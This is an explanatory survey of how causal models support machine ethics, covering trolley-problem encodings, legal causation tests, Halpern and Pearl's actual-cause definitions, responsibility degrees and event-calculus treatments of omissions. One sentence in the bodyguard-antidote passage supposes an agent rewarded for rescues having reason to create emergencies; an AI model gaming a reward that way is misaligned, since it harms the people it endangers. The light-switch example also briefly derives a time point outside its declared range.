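# Causal models in machine ethics: how an agent can work out what its actions cause and judge them

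## Why moral judgement of an action needs a causal model

Machine ethics is the branch of artificial intelligence research that tries to build machines whose behaviour towards people, and perhaps towards other machines, is ethically acceptable. Anderson and Anderson (2007) argued in *Machine Ethics* that such machines need to represent ethical principles explicitly. Many machines behave acceptably without doing so because their designers left them no opportunity to do harm. The philosopher James Moor called these implicit ethical agents, and Tolmeijer et al. (2020) repeat his classification in *Implementations in Machine Ethics*. An explicit ethical agent draws on ethical knowledge or reasoning when it decides what to do.

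Some philosophers doubt that machine ethics is a coherent project. *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) objects that weak versions set a standard for "having an ethics" that nobody would normally think sufficient, while strong versions, about artificial moral agents, may describe nothing that currently exists. Much of the technical work needs neither version. In *Action Languages Based Actual Causality for Computational Ethics*, Sarmiento, Inoue and colleagues (2022) use "agent" to mean only a technical object that takes in information from its environment and acts to change it. They want to embed in it a supervisor that holds its actions to a set of moral prescriptions. Developers of coding agents can now write ethical expectations into configuration files as plain-language instructions, a practice that *Ethics by Configuration* (2026) surveys. Researchers in the formal tradition instead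 write a principle as a rule that a program applies to reach a verdict on an action, which the program can do only if it has information about what the action does.

Under Isaac Asimov's fictional First Law of Robotics, a robot may not injure a human being or, through inaction, allow one to come to harm. To obey, the robot must know which of its movements would injure someone and which harms it could prevent. Nallur (2020), in *Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics*, describes an experiment in which Vanderelst and Winfield put Asimov's laws into a humanoid robot. They added a "consequence engine", which used a model of the world and of the robot itself to predict every few seconds where the robot's current plan would lead. When a predicted state broke a law, it received a heavy penalty and the engine replaced the robot's goals. Apart from the few penalties that encode the laws, the design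 is devoted to predicting what would happen.

Other principles also require a causal model. Act utilitarianism forbids an action if some alternative has better consequences overall, and a consequence is something the action causes. Even a flat prohibition on killing is partly causal because, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in the Law* points out, a verb such as "killing" implies that the act caused a death. Principles about means and ends require more than a list of the action's outcomes. Kant's formula that people must not serve merely as means, and the doctrine of double effect, a traditional principle for acts with both good and bad effects, depend on whether the harm was the means to the good.

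### Two shortcuts through the trolley problem

Philippa Foot's 1967 trolley problem is the field's standard test case. *Modelling Moral Reasoning and Ethical Responsibility with Logic Programming* (Berreby, Bourgne and Ganascia, 2015) uses a version in which a train is about to run over five workmen. The agent can throw a switch that sends it onto a side track, where it will kill one person. In a variant there is no switch, but the agent can push an onlooker off a bridge, and the train will hit the onlooker and stop before it reaches the five. People tend to accept throwing the switch and reject the push, although in both cases one person dies and five are saved. Throwing the switch saves the workmen whether or not anyone is on the side track, whereas the push saves them only because the train hits the onlooker.

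A programmer can represent either case without modelling any of this, and Sarmiento and colleagues describe two shortcuts that earlier work took. The first is to write the deaths into the actions as built-in effects, so that "pull the lever" has the effect that one person dies and "do nothing" has the effect that five die. This treats pulling the lever like shooting someone. The death is part of the act itself, so the act counts as intrinsically bad with respect to the right to life, and so does doing nothing. A principle that bans intrinsically bad acts will then forbid both options, only because of how they were encoded. The shortcut also erases the difference between the switch and the push, because both are now encoded as "one dies, five live".

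Berreby and colleagues find a related fault in an earlier program by Pereira and Saptawijaya. Its rules labelled the push "intentional killing" and the switch "non-intentional killing", and another rule excluded intentional killings. The verdicts match common intuition, but the programmer had already made the moral judgement by choosing the labels. Every new variation of the story also needs its own program and labels.

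The other shortcut is to compare the first state of the world with the last and attribute every change to the action in between. This does not treat pulling the lever as wrong in itself, but it blames the agent for changes that others caused. Sarmiento and colleagues imagine a hitman who shoots one of the people on the tracks before the train diverts. That person was alive at the start and is dead at the end, so the comparison attributes the death to the agent at the lever. Such errors are unavoidable once several agents can act in the same period, as they usually can outside thought experiments. According to Sarmiento and colleagues, the shortcuts looked viable because trolley cases have few factors, few possible actions and certain outcomes.

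Their remedy is to describe the dynamics, so that the lever acts on the train's movement rather than directly on anyone's life. Berreby and colleagues had built a model of this kind. The train starts on section 0 of the main track, with the five on section 4 and the one person on section 3 of the side track. Throwing the switch puts the train on the side track. The model also includes automatic events, which occur as soon as their conditions hold, without any agent choosing them. One moves the train forward one section at a time, and another, the crash, occurs when the train and people are on the same section. No line of the model directly links the switch to a death. The program derives the crash at time 4, along with the sequence of train positions that leads from the switch to the crash.

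### Outcomes that would have happened anyway

An agent that can run a model forward can run it twice, once with the action and once without it. It could then handle the hitman case by comparing what happened with what would have happened without the action, instead of with the starting state. This is the but-for test, under which A caused B if and only if B would not have happened without A. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes it as by far the dominant explicit test of factual causation in Anglo-American tort and criminal law. Under this test, the agent at the lever did not cause the death of the hitman's victim, who would have been dead with or without the diversion.

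The but-for test fails under overdetermination, where another factor would have been enough to produce the outcome without the act in question. A stock legal example, which Halpern and Pearl's *Causes and Explanations* (2013) takes up, has two fires advancing on a house. Suppose they arrive together and either alone would have burned it down. The house would still have burned if only one fire had reached it, so under the but-for test neither fire caused the loss.

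Preemption is the form of overdetermination in which one sufficient factor takes effect first and cuts off the other. In the standard example, given by Berreby and colleagues, Suzy throws a rock and shatters a bottle while Billy stands by, ready to throw a second rock if she does not. The bottle would have shattered even without Suzy's throw, so by the but-for test she did not break it. Billy never threw, so by this test nobody's throw caused the bottle to shatter.

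Courts do not accept such results, so their decisions depart from their official test. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they universally impose liability where two culpable acts were each sufficient for the harm, and when one factor preempts another, they attach liability only to the one that took effect. A machine's supervisor that applied the official test literally would clear the machine of any harm that someone else was ready to do. This matters in practice because pollution and economic loss often have several sufficient sources. Sarmiento and colleagues therefore build on the NESS test, under which a cause is a necessary element of a set of actual conditions sufficient for the outcome.

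### One death on one occasion, and who answers for it

All these tests concern actual causation, which is whether a particular event helped to bring about a particular outcome on a particular occasion. General causation is about tendencies. Philosophers call general causation "type" causation and actual causation "token" causation. *Effects of Causes and Causes of Effects* (2021) describes a lawsuit that treated the two separately. In 2014 more than three thousand women sued Pfizer, claiming that its drug Lipitor had given them diabetes. They had to show that Lipitor can cause diabetes, and then that it had caused diabetes in the individual women whose cases the lawyers had selected for close examination. The court found the general claim unproven for doses of 10, 20 and 40 milligrams and open to consideration at 80, and found the specific claim unproven in the selected cases.

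An ethical supervisor judges one action in one situation, so it needs to identify actual causation. It can do this before the action is taken by simulating the course of events and looking for causes in the simulation. It still needs general knowledge of causal laws. As Wright (1987) explains in *The Efficiency Theory of Causation and Responsibility*, a causal law lists abstract conditions that together suffice for a result, for example that a blow of a certain force, applied in a certain way to a box of a certain construction, flattens it. An actual instance of causation requires a real blow and a real box, with every other condition in the law also met. The formal difficulty lies in moving from laws to instances. *Counterfactual Spaces* (2026) notes that existing frameworks all define general causation precisely, but researchers have not found a universal mathematical definition of actual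 causation.

Establishing a cause does not yet establish blame. Wright, a legal scholar whose account of causation Fumerton and Kress (2001), in *Causation and the Law*, called the most successful and influential recent work in its area, divides the question of liability for a civil wrong into three stages of inquiry:

1. Wrongful conduct: did the defendant behave wrongfully, for instance intentionally or negligently?
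2. Actual causation: did the wrongful aspect of that conduct contribute to the injury?
3. Limits on liability, which lawyers call "proximate cause": does some principle absolve the defendant all the same?

Wright holds that only the inquiry into actual causation is causal, whatever lawyers call the limits on liability. Wright and Puppe (2016), in *Causation*, give the main grounds for absolving someone who did cause the harm: the injury would almost certainly have occurred anyway through a condition for which nobody is responsible, a highly unexpected further cause intervened, or the injury did not come from the risk that made the conduct wrongful. The first ground closely resembles the but-for test, and Wright and Puppe complain that people often confuse the two.

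Wright illustrates the separation with the nursery rhyme in which a kingdom falls for want of a horseshoe nail. The economist Robert Cooter called it absurd to conclude that the missing nail caused the downfall. Wright replies that it is absurd only if "caused" means "was responsible for". The missing nail was plainly a cause in the sense of one contributing condition among many, since the kingdom would have stood if the nail had been there. Not every lawyer draws the line where Wright does, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a continuing dispute over whether proximate cause is a matter of policy or of causal fact.

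Sarmiento and colleagues adopt Wright's requirement that the causal inquiry be factual and independent of policy choices. Berreby and colleagues build the same division into their program, which puts a layer of ethical rules on top of an "ethics-free" model of the world. A programmer can then replace the ethical rules without changing the model of the train.

### A light switch in five lines

Both programs are declarative models. The programmer writes down facts and laws, and a general-purpose solver derives what follows; nobody writes the steps of the derivation. Berreby and colleagues and Sarmiento and colleagues both use answer set programming (ASP), a form of logic programming. Here is a complete program about a light:

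```
time(0..2).
occurs(press_on, 0).
holds(light_on, T+1) :- occurs(press_on, T).
clipped(light_on, T) :- occurs(press_off, T).
holds(light_on, T+1) :- holds(light_on, T), not clipped(light_on, T), time(T).
```

The sign `:-` means "if". The part of a rule to its left is the head, the part to its right is the body, and a rule without a body is a fact. The first line gives the time points 0, 1 and 2, and the second is the fact that someone presses "on" at time 0. The third line is an effect rule by which pressing "on" at any time T makes the light on at T+1. The fourth is an effect rule for switching off, which "clips" the light, meaning that the light stops being on. `light_on` is a fluent, a condition that can change over time.

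The last line is the inertia rule. A light that is on stays on unless something clips it. Without this rule, the solver could derive nothing about the light after time 1, and the programmer would have to restate every unchanged fact at each time step. The solver derives `holds(light_on, 1)` from the five lines, and `holds(light_on, 2)` and `holds(light_on, 3)` follow by inertia.

Here, `not clipped(...)` succeeds when the program cannot derive that the light was clipped. If the fact `occurs(press_off, 1)` is added, the program no longer derives the conclusions for times 2 and 3. Logicians call this kind of reasoning non-monotonic, because old conclusions may no longer follow once new information is added. *Logic Programming and Machine Ethics* (2020) gives this as a reason for using such reasoning in ethics, where rules usually have exceptions.

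An answer set is a set of conclusions that the rules support exactly. We check a candidate set by removing every rule with a `not` condition that the candidate contradicts, deleting the remaining `not` conditions, and finding the smallest set that satisfies the rules that are left. The candidate is an answer set if it equals this smallest set. For example, in one candidate, the light is on at time 1 and then goes out by itself. This candidate includes no clipping, so the inertia rule stays, and the smallest set has the light still on at times 2 and 3. The two sets differ, so the program rules out a light that goes out without a cause.

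*Towards Ethical Machines Via Logic Programming* (2019) explains that a program may have one answer set, several or none, and that each answer set represents a possible solution. Berreby and colleagues use this to represent choice. A rule that requires exactly one of "push" and "switch" produces one candidate solution for each action. A constraint is a rule without a head, and it rules out any answer set in which its body is true. Constraints can therefore remove solutions that contain an impermissible action, which leaves only the switch in their trolley model.

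Light switches also show why a causal model should record events separately from their effects. Sarmiento and colleagues consider someone who presses a switch when the light is already on. The press occurs but changes nothing, and a supervisor needs both facts to assign effects to actions. In another of their cases, the press overheats a defective circuit and starts a fire. They advise against including "fire" in the definition of pressing a switch, for the same reason that "death" should not be in the definition of pulling a lever. Instead, they treat the outbreak of fire as an automatic event that the press and the defective circuit trigger together.

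Researchers model what actions cause using three families of formalism. Structural equations specify how each variable depends on others, and *AUDITA* (2026) applies them to incidents among autonomous software agents. Event and action languages, such as those used in the train and light examples, describe what events require and what they change. Logics of agency, the best known of which is STIT ("seeing to it that"), express directly what an agent brings about by its choices. None of this bears on "agent causation" in the metaphysics of free will, the idea that a person, and not any event involving the person, can be the source of an action.

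## Structural equations and the counterfactual definition of cause

David Hume in 1748 defined a cause as an object followed by another that, without the first, "never had existed". The but-for test is the legal form of this idea. As *Causes and Explanations* recounts, the philosopher David Lewis gave Hume's idea a formal basis in 1973 and extended it to chains, so that C causes E if a series of events runs from C to E and each depends on the one before. The computer scientists Judea Pearl and Joseph Halpern also start from dependence, but they look for it under altered conditions, since an outcome that did not depend on an action as things stood may depend on it once we hold certain other facts fixed. They use structural equation models to work out what follows from holding a fact fixed.

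### Equations, settings and interventions

A structural equation model M has exogenous and endogenous variables. Exogenous variables take their values from outside the model, and each endogenous variable has an equation that determines its value from the values of other variables. A setting, written u, assigns a value to every exogenous variable.

Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, gives the example of a dry forest in which lightning may strike (L = 1) and an arsonist may drop a lit match (MD = 1). The exogenous variable is a pair of numbers (i, j), which stands for whatever leads to the match and the lightning. If either is enough to burn down the forest (FF = 1), the equations are:

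```
MD = i
L  = j
FF = max(L, MD)
```

In the setting (1, 1), both events happen and the forest burns. If the fire needed both events, the last equation would be FF = min(L, MD).

These equations work in one direction, like assignments in a computer program. If X = Y + U, then raising Y raises X, but forcing X to a new value doesn't change Y. Halpern considers only acyclic models, whose variables can be ordered so that none affects an earlier one. Every setting then has exactly one solution, which a program can find by calculating the variables in that order.

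An intervention fixes a variable at a chosen value and ignores the equation that normally determines it. To ask what would have happened without the lightning, we replace L = j with L = 0, leave the other equations alone and solve again. In the setting (1, 1), the match still burns the forest down:

```
(M, u) ⊨ [L ← 0] FF = 1
```

This reads: "in model M with setting u, if L were set to 0, FF would be 1."

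Intervening on a variable differs from learning its value. *Counterfactual Spaces* illustrates this with a student who skipped a revision class and failed the exam. We can ask whether the student would have passed if someone had forced them to attend, or if we had observed them attending. The answers may differ, because a student who chooses to attend may also study at home. Replacing the equation for attendance answers the question about forcing.

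Halpern and Pearl argue that their definition of cause is not circular, even though it relies on a model that already contains causal laws. They say the equations record only general knowledge, such as that matches can start forest fires, and the definition uses that knowledge to decide whether arson caused the fire of June 10, 2000.

### The 2015 definition

X = x is a but-for cause of an outcome φ if both actually occurred and φ would not have occurred had X been set to some other value x′. In this notation, the second condition is `(M, u) ⊨ [X ← x′] ¬φ` for some x′ ≠ x.

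This test fails in cases of preemption, and Lewis's chains do not help once the backup cause is under way. Suppose Billy now throws a rock too instead of standing by. Suzy's rock shatters the bottle a moment before Billy's would have. If her rock had vanished just before impact, Billy's would still have shattered the bottle, so the shattering does not depend on the last link of her chain.

Halpern's 2015 definition relaxes the but-for test in one respect. X = x, where X may be one variable or several, is an actual cause of φ in (M, u) if three conditions hold:

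- AC1: The cause and the effect both happened, so `(M, u) ⊨ X = x ∧ φ`.
- AC2: There is a set W of variables, with actual values w, and an alternative value x′ such that `(M, u) ⊨ [X ← x′, W ← w] ¬φ`. In other words, changing the cause removes the effect while the variables in W keep the values they actually had.
- AC3: X is minimal, so no smaller part of X = x satisfies AC1 and AC2.

The set W may be empty, in which case AC2 is the but-for condition. Any individual event that passes the but-for test is therefore also an actual cause. AC3 excludes irrelevant events from a cause. Without it, if dropping a cigarette caused a fire, then dropping the cigarette and sneezing would also have caused it. When a cause consists of several events, Halpern calls each of them part of a cause.

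### Why Suzy counts and Billy does not

The model needs variables for who throws (ST for Suzy, BT for Billy), whose rock hits the intact bottle (SH and BH) and whether the bottle shatters (BS). The setting makes both children throw:

```
ST = 1
BT = 1
SH = ST
BH = BT and not SH
BS = SH or BH
```

Solving the equations from the top gives SH = 1, BH = 0 and BS = 1. Billy's rock does not hit the bottle because Suzy's has already broken it.

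If we set ST to 0 and hold nothing fixed, SH becomes 0, BH becomes 1 and the bottle still shatters. The variable to hold fixed is BH. In the actual course of events, Billy's rock did not hit, so AC2 permits us to keep BH at 0 while we remove Suzy's throw. Now SH = 0 and BH = 0, so BS = 0:

```
(M, u) ⊨ [ST ← 0, BH ← 0] BS = 0
```

Suzy's throw is a single event, so it has no smaller part that could do the work, and it is an actual cause.

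To test Billy's throw, we set BT to 0 and look for variables to hold at their actual values. ST and SH are both 1 whether we hold them there or let the equations calculate them, so Suzy's rock still hits and the bottle shatters. Holding BH at 0 doesn't change this, so no choice of W works. Removing both throws would save the bottle, but Suzy's throw satisfies AC2 on its own, so AC3 rules out the pair and Billy's throw is not even part of a cause.

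The definition distinguishes the two children because it allows us to hold Billy's miss fixed. Applying the but-for test to groups of events would not give this result. In *Tracing Actual Causes with Counterfactual Witness Maps*, Woydt, Kersting and colleagues (2026) find that four pairs of variables in this model pass such a test, and Billy's throw belongs to two of them.

Critics object that this permission lets the test break the model's own laws. We imagine that Suzy does not throw, that Billy does, and that his rock misses an intact bottle, although under the model's laws it would hit.

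Another worry is that the variables SH and BH already build in the answer about whose throw caused the shattering. Halpern and Pearl respond with a version whose variables don't identify whose rock hits. It has two equations for each moment i. The bottle is hit at i if a rock arrives then and the bottle was not already shattered at i − 1, and it is shattered at i if it was shattered at i − 1 or is hit at i. Suzy's rock arrives at moment 1 and Billy's at moment 2. The test of Suzy's throw holds fixed the actual fact that no hit occurs at moment 2. The verdicts are the same as before, although the equations now treat both throwers alike.

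The model must include a variable whose value depends on which rock broke the bottle. If it has only ST, BT and BS, with the equation BS = ST or BT, nothing in it distinguishes Suzy's throw from Billy's. Halpern and Pearl compare this to evidence in court. To show which of two gunmen killed the victim, a lawyer points to something that would have been different if the other had done it, such as the side on which the bullet entered.

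### When both rocks hit together

If the two rocks instead strike at the same instant, each with enough force to shatter the bottle alone, Suzy's hit no longer prevents Billy's. The equation for his hit becomes BH = BT, and SH, BH and BS are all 1.

If we remove Suzy's throw, BH stays at 1 and the bottle shatters. This time there is no miss to hold fixed, because every variable that could be held is actually 1, so her throw alone fails AC2, and so does Billy's. The bottle survives if we remove both throws but not if we remove only one, so the two throws together are the cause and each is part of it. If the bottle were so thick that both rocks were needed to break it, each throw would be a but-for cause and so a cause in its own right.

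An ethical rule therefore has to specify whether it covers parts of causes or only complete causes. If a rule against causing a death covered only complete causes, and two agents fired at the same moment, each with a shot that was enough to kill, neither would have broken the rule. Halpern remarks that what people ordinarily call causes often correspond to parts of causes in his definition, so a supervisor would have to check for parts as well.

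Whether something counts as a cause or only as part of one can also depend on the choice of variables. Halpern returns to the forest in which lightning and match are each sufficient, and adds a variable B for "match but no lightning". The equation for the fire becomes FF = L or B, and the forest burns in the same circumstances as before. But B is actually 0, and if we hold it there and remove the lightning, there is no fire. The lightning is now a cause by itself, and the match is no longer even part of a cause. Halpern defends this result by arguing that anyone who adds only B evidently wants to know whether the fire was due to lightning. That defence works for an honest investigator, but nothing in the definition prevents an arsonist's lawyer, who could add the same variable to clear the client.

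### Three versions and the cases behind them

The 2001 version of Halpern and Pearl's *Causes and Explanations* allowed the test to change other variables from their actual values, which a later rule prohibited. To show that Suzy's throw was a cause when her rock hit first, one could suppose that Billy never threw, so that whether the bottle shattered depended on Suzy's throw. But supposing that Suzy never threw would make the outcome depend on Billy's throw in the same way. The 2001 version therefore also required sufficiency. If we return the candidate cause to its actual value and keep the supposed changes, the outcome must occur, even when we also return any of the remaining variables to their actual values. Billy's throw fails this requirement because the bottle survives when Suzy does not throw, Billy throws, and BH is returned to its actual value of 0.

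Hopkins and Pearl then found a case in which the requirement was too weak. A prisoner dies if A loads B's gun and B shoots, or if C loads and shoots his own gun. In their example, A loads B's gun, B does not shoot, and C shoots the prisoner. The equation for the death is D = (A and B) or C, with A = 1, B = 0 and C = 1. Under the 2001 version, we may suppose that B shoots and C does not. The death then depends on A's loading, so A counts as a cause of the death even though C's gun killed the prisoner.

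The 2005 version blocks this by requiring the outcome to occur under every subset of the supposed changes, not just when we make all of them. If we change only C's action and B still does not shoot, the prisoner lives even though A loaded the gun, so A's loading is no longer a cause.

More counterexamples followed, and many had the same source, since the test could still invent events that never happened:

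- A bodyguard puts an antidote in a victim's coffee. The assassin has had a change of heart and added no poison, and the victim survives. Under the 2005 version, the antidote caused the survival, because we may suppose that the coffee was poisoned.
- Candidate A beats B by 17 votes to 2. If a third candidate joins the ballot and gets no votes at all, the two people who voted against A become causes of A's victory. To see this, suppose that eight of A's voters switch to the newcomer. A then leads by 9 to 8, and if one of B's voters also switched, there would be a tie.
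- An engineer diverts a train from the left track to the right, and the tracks rejoin further on. If the model has a variable for whether each track is blocked, diverting the train counts as a cause of its arrival, because we may suppose that the left track was blocked.

Halpern (2008), in *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures*, concluded from such cases that there must be more to causality than structural equations. He added a ranking of how normal different courses of events are, to exclude far-fetched suppositions such as a blocked track from the test. Schumacher pointed out in 2014 that the ranking fails if both tracks are actually blocked. Under the 2005 version, diverting the train then counts as a cause of its not arriving, because we may suppose that the left track was clear, which is more normal than the actual situation.

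The 2015 version removes the common source of these verdicts by letting us hold other variables only at their actual values. Nobody poisoned the coffee and no voter switched, so we can't suppose that they did. Diverting the train makes no difference when both tracks are clear or both are blocked. The separate sufficiency requirement becomes unnecessary, since restoring the candidate cause to its actual value restores what happened. The 2015 version is strictly more demanding than the two earlier ones, since Halpern proves that every part of a cause under it is a cause under both of them. It also takes less computation to check.

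The antidote and the absence of poison together still form a cause of the victim's survival, so a supervisor that credits agents for parts of causes would give the bodyguard some credit for a needless antidote. The problem is worse if the assassin poisons the coffee only because the bodyguard has added the antidote, perhaps to make the bodyguard look good. If we hold the poisoning fixed and remove the antidote, the victim dies. The antidote is then a full cause of survival under all three versions, even though adding it led to the poisoning. Halpern relies on normality here, because it would be abnormal for this assassin to use poison when there was no antidote. Without that consideration, an agent that earned credit for rescues would have a reason to create emergencies.

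The versions can disagree about ordinary questions of liability. In Halpern's example, company A dumps 100 kilograms of pollutant into a river, company B dumps 60, and the fish die. If it takes 120 kilograms to kill the fish, each company is a but-for cause. If it takes 50, the earlier versions make each company a cause separately, while the 2015 version makes only the two together a cause. If it takes 80, A is a cause under every version, and B is not a cause under the 2015 version. Under the earlier versions, B is a cause if A could have dumped 50 kilograms, but not if A's only alternative was to dump nothing. Halpern observes that the law would typically treat B as a contributor, and he doubts that the answer should depend on what else A could have done. He suggests that a measure of degree may work better than a yes-or-no answer.

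### Degrees of responsibility

Chockler and Halpern's *Responsibility and Blame* defines an event's degree of responsibility for an outcome. The degree is 0 if the event is not a cause of the outcome. If it is a cause, the degree is 1/(k + 1), where k is the smallest number of other variables whose values we must change before the outcome depends on the event. Chockler and Halpern built the measure on the 2001 definition of cause, which permits such changes.

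In an election with eleven voters that one candidate wins 11–0, no single vote is decisive, because changing one leaves the result at 10–1. If five other people had voted for the opponent, the result would have been 6–5 and each remaining vote for the winner would have been decisive. So k = 5, and each voter has a degree of responsibility of 1/6. If the actual result was 6–5, each winning vote was already decisive, so k = 0 and each of those voters has degree 1. The five people who voted for the loser have degree 0. In a 1001–0 victory, each voter has degree 1/501.

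The 2015 definition gives the same fractions in a different way. In the 11–0 election, six votes must change to reverse the result, so each cause is a group of six votes, and each vote in the group is one sixth of that cause. In the 6–5 election, changing any one winning vote reverses the result, so each winning vote is a complete cause.

The degrees of responsibility in a group need not add up to 1. Eleven voters with 1/6 each add up to 11/6, and six decisive voters add up to 6, so a court could not use the degrees directly to divide damages. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014) warns that the degree does not behave like a probability, although it lies between 0 and 1. *Causality and Responsibility for Formal Verification and Beyond* (2016) reports that it matches how people allocate responsibility "at a qualitative level", which supports the ordering of cases more than the exact fractions.

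The degree of responsibility also depends on which suppositions the modeller allows. When Suzy's rock hits first, her degree is 1 if we may hold Billy's miss fixed, because he did miss and so we change nothing. If the modeller rules out the case where Billy throws at an intact bottle and misses, we have to suppose that he did not throw. This is one change, so Suzy's degree falls to 1/2. Billy's degree is 0 in both cases.

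Chockler and Halpern deliberately leave intentions and the alternatives open to the agent out of their degree of responsibility, and they treat blame, which depends on what the agent believed, as a separate quantity. The measure is still useful to engineers, because a component with degree 1 for a system's working is a single point of failure, and a low degree for every component indicates redundancy.

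### What the approach offers an ethical agent

An agent that reviews its conduct will want to know what would have happened if it had acted otherwise. To find out with a structural equation model, the agent keeps the setting as it was, replaces the equation for its own action and solves the rest. In Suzy's case, `[ST ← 0] BS = 1` shows that the bottle would have broken even if she hadn't thrown, and AC2 shows that her throw still broke it. Wright's separation of actual causation from the limits on liability requires both results, and the same five equations provide them.

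*Counterfactual Spaces* objects to assumptions such as acyclicity and disputes that interventions are the right foundation for counterfactuals in general. People often imagine alternatives in which nobody intervenes, as in the question about observing the student in class. This objection to interventions has less force for an agent asking about its own choice, because the agent imagines acting differently while everything that led up to the choice stays the same.

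Over two decades, researchers have based accounts of responsibility, blame, explanation and harm on Halpern and Pearl's definitions, and have extended the definitions to models with chance. *Structure-Based Causes and Explanations in the Independent Choice Logic* (Finzi and Lukasiewicz, 2012) combines them with a formalism for reasoning about actions, so that a model can include explicit actions and general rules over many objects. Woydt and colleagues have now given an algorithm that provably finds every actual cause in an acyclic model under the 2015 version of the definition. There are also rival definitions within the structural equations framework, including Sander Beckers's counterfactual version of the NESS test.

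Causation is also not transitive under these definitions, so a program tracing responsibility through a sequence of events cannot simply join two causal links into a longer one. It has to test the first event against the final outcome. Halpern and Pearl take an example from the philosopher Ned Hall, in which Billy is in hospital with a disease that is not fatal. One dose of medicine cures him and two would kill him. Monday's doctor treats him, which causes Tuesday's doctor not to, and that omission causes Billy to be alive on Wednesday. Yet Monday's treatment did not cause him to be alive, because without it he would have received his single dose on Tuesday and lived.

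In Halpern and Pearl's account, every verdict about causation depends on the chosen variables and equations, and they don't claim that a situation has one correct model. They consider this dependence an advantage because people can then argue about whether the model is a good one, which is what they dispute in court anyway. Halpern and Pearl admit that they have no general theory for choosing the variables.

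Whether a failure to act counts as a cause depends heavily on the choice of variables. If Monday's doctor forgets the medicine, the variable for treatment has the value 0, and this value is a but-for cause of Billy's still being ill on Tuesday. The omission enters the equations like any other event. But the hospital has 99 other doctors, any of whom could have given him the dose, and if the modeller adds variables for them, their failures to treat Billy also become causes.

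## Event models that include omissions, prevention and other agents' choices

In an event model, another doctor at the hospital omitted to treat Billy only if that doctor could have treated him at that moment. A doctor who had no medicine therefore did not omit to treat him.

In 2015, Berreby and colleagues objected that structural equations miss two distinctions that matter for responsibility, one between conditions and the events that change them and the other between acting and omitting to act. They built their account on the event calculus, a logic programming framework that Robert Kowalski and Marek Sergot introduced in 1986. Their first version covered only a single action at the start of a story. *Event-Based and Scenario-Based Causality for Computational Ethics* (Berreby, Bourgne and Ganascia, 2018) extended it to plans of several actions and added omissions. Sarmiento and colleagues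 count the 2018 model among the first definitions of actual cause in an action language.

### What holds, what is possible and what occurs

The domain description lists the events, their preconditions and effects, and the fluents that are true at the start. General rules, the same for every story, then work out what happens:

- Fluents persist by inertia, as in the light-switch program, unless the modeller marks one as lasting only a single moment, like the train's position on a section of track.
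- An event is complete when all its preconditions hold.
- An automatic event is possible as soon as it is complete. An action also needs an agent to perform it.
- A possible event occurs unless another possible event has priority over it.

When the train reaches the section where the workmen stand, two automatic events are possible, running on to the next section or crashing into the men. The crash has priority, so the train stops there. *Cadre déclaratif modulaire d’évaluation d’actions selon différents principes éthiques* (Berreby, Bourgne and Ganascia, 2018), a French journal article, gives a medical example that needs more priorities. A doctor gives an experimental treatment to 100 patients. It kills 30 of them, and their livers then save 30 others. Each liver can go to only one person, so the modeller has to say which transplant goes first, and the article arbitrarily favours the lowest-numbered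 patients.

The model specifies when an agent can perform an action, but nothing in it makes the agent do so. Berreby and colleagues call this the agent's "free will". It therefore matters a great deal which events the modeller classes as automatic. In the medical example, the transplants are automatic, although a surgeon would ordinarily decide whether to perform them, because, as the article explains, choosing the treatment means choosing the whole protocol, including the transplants. If the transplants were another surgeon's actions, the doctor's choice would have a weaker causal relation to them.

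### How a program generates an omission

An agent omits an action at a given time if the action is complete, no event with priority overtakes it, and the agent does not perform it. Each omission is tied to a particular action, so Berreby and colleagues avoid "negative events", which philosophers find troublesome. This also means that if a bystander could throw a drowning child a rope, swim out or call for help, and does none of these, the program derives three omissions rather than one failure to help.

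An omission changes nothing in the world, but it needs effects to cause anything, so the program gives it the reverse of the omitted action's effects. If pulling the child out would end the fluent `in_water`, omitting to pull the child out has the effect `in_water`. The child was already in the water, so the state of the world does not change, but the program now links the omission to the fluent. If `in_water` is a precondition of the automatic event `drown`, and the child drowns, the omission caused the drowning.

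This works only if no action has an effect that already holds, as Berreby and colleagues acknowledge. Suppose a light is on and an agent could press "on" again but doesn't. Pressing would make the light on, so in the model the omission ends `light_on`, and the light goes out because nobody touched the switch. To avoid this, the modeller has to make "the light is off" a precondition of pressing "on". The model can then no longer represent someone pressing the switch to no effect, which Sarmiento and colleagues want a supervisor to be able to record.

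Another rule keeps an omission from recurring at every time point while the action's preconditions hold. An agent who omits an action at one time point, perhaps only by hesitating, cannot perform it at the next, even if its preconditions still hold. The published rule applies only to the time point right after the omission. If the preconditions still hold after that, the action becomes possible again, and the agent may omit it again.

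### Causes, enables, prevents, excludes

Berreby and colleagues use "volition" for any action or omission, since both are decisions. An event can make a precondition of a later event true, or it can end one, and the later event can be automatic or a volition. This gives four relations:

| | The later event is automatic ("strong") | The later event is a volition ("weak") |
|---|---|---|
| The earlier event makes a precondition true ("supporting") | causes | enables |
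| The earlier event ends a precondition ("opposing") | prevents | excludes |

If John harms Sam, John causes the harm. If John tells Pat where Sam is and Pat harms Sam, John enables Pat's action but Pat causes the harm, because Pat could have had the same information and chosen not to act on it. Any kind of earlier event can enable a crime, including a storm or an omission.

Someone who supplies the preconditions for another agent's action enables the action if that agent performs it, and enables the omission if the agent does not. Berreby and colleagues mention a donor whose charity never hands out the donated medical supplies, and a host who knowingly gives a cocktail to an alcoholic who doesn't drink it. The donor still deserves credit for the gift, while the charity's blame increases. The host is still blameworthy, and the guest may deserve extra praise.

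Excluding an action also excludes its omission. Someone who cuts the bystander's rope makes a rescue by rope impossible, so the bystander can no longer be at fault for not throwing it.

Only "causes" can be chained without restriction. Throwing the switch causes the train to run along the first section of the side track, which causes it to run along the next, and so on to the crash, so throwing the switch causes the crash. Causation is not transitive under Halpern and Pearl's definitions, as the case of Monday's and Tuesday's doctors showed. That case is not a counterexample in the event model if illness is a precondition of treatment. Once Monday's doctor has cured Billy, Tuesday's doctor has no treatment to omit, so no omission links the cure to Billy's survival.

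A chain of causes can also end in one of the other relations. For example, if one event causes a second, which enables a third, then the first enables the third. But the chain stops at a volition. Suppose John lends Pat a fire extinguisher and Pat uses it to prevent an explosion. Berreby and colleagues think that deciding whether John prevented the explosion, or whether there should be a separate concept of "enabling to prevent", requires a philosophical position, and they do not take one.

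The rules printed in the 2018 conference paper cover only causal chains whose last link is "causes" or "enables". The French article by Berreby and colleagues adds a rule for chains that end in "prevents", which the program needs for the trolley problem. Pushing the onlooker causes the train to hit him, and this collision prevents the crash with the five workmen. The added rule lets the program conclude that the push prevented the crash.

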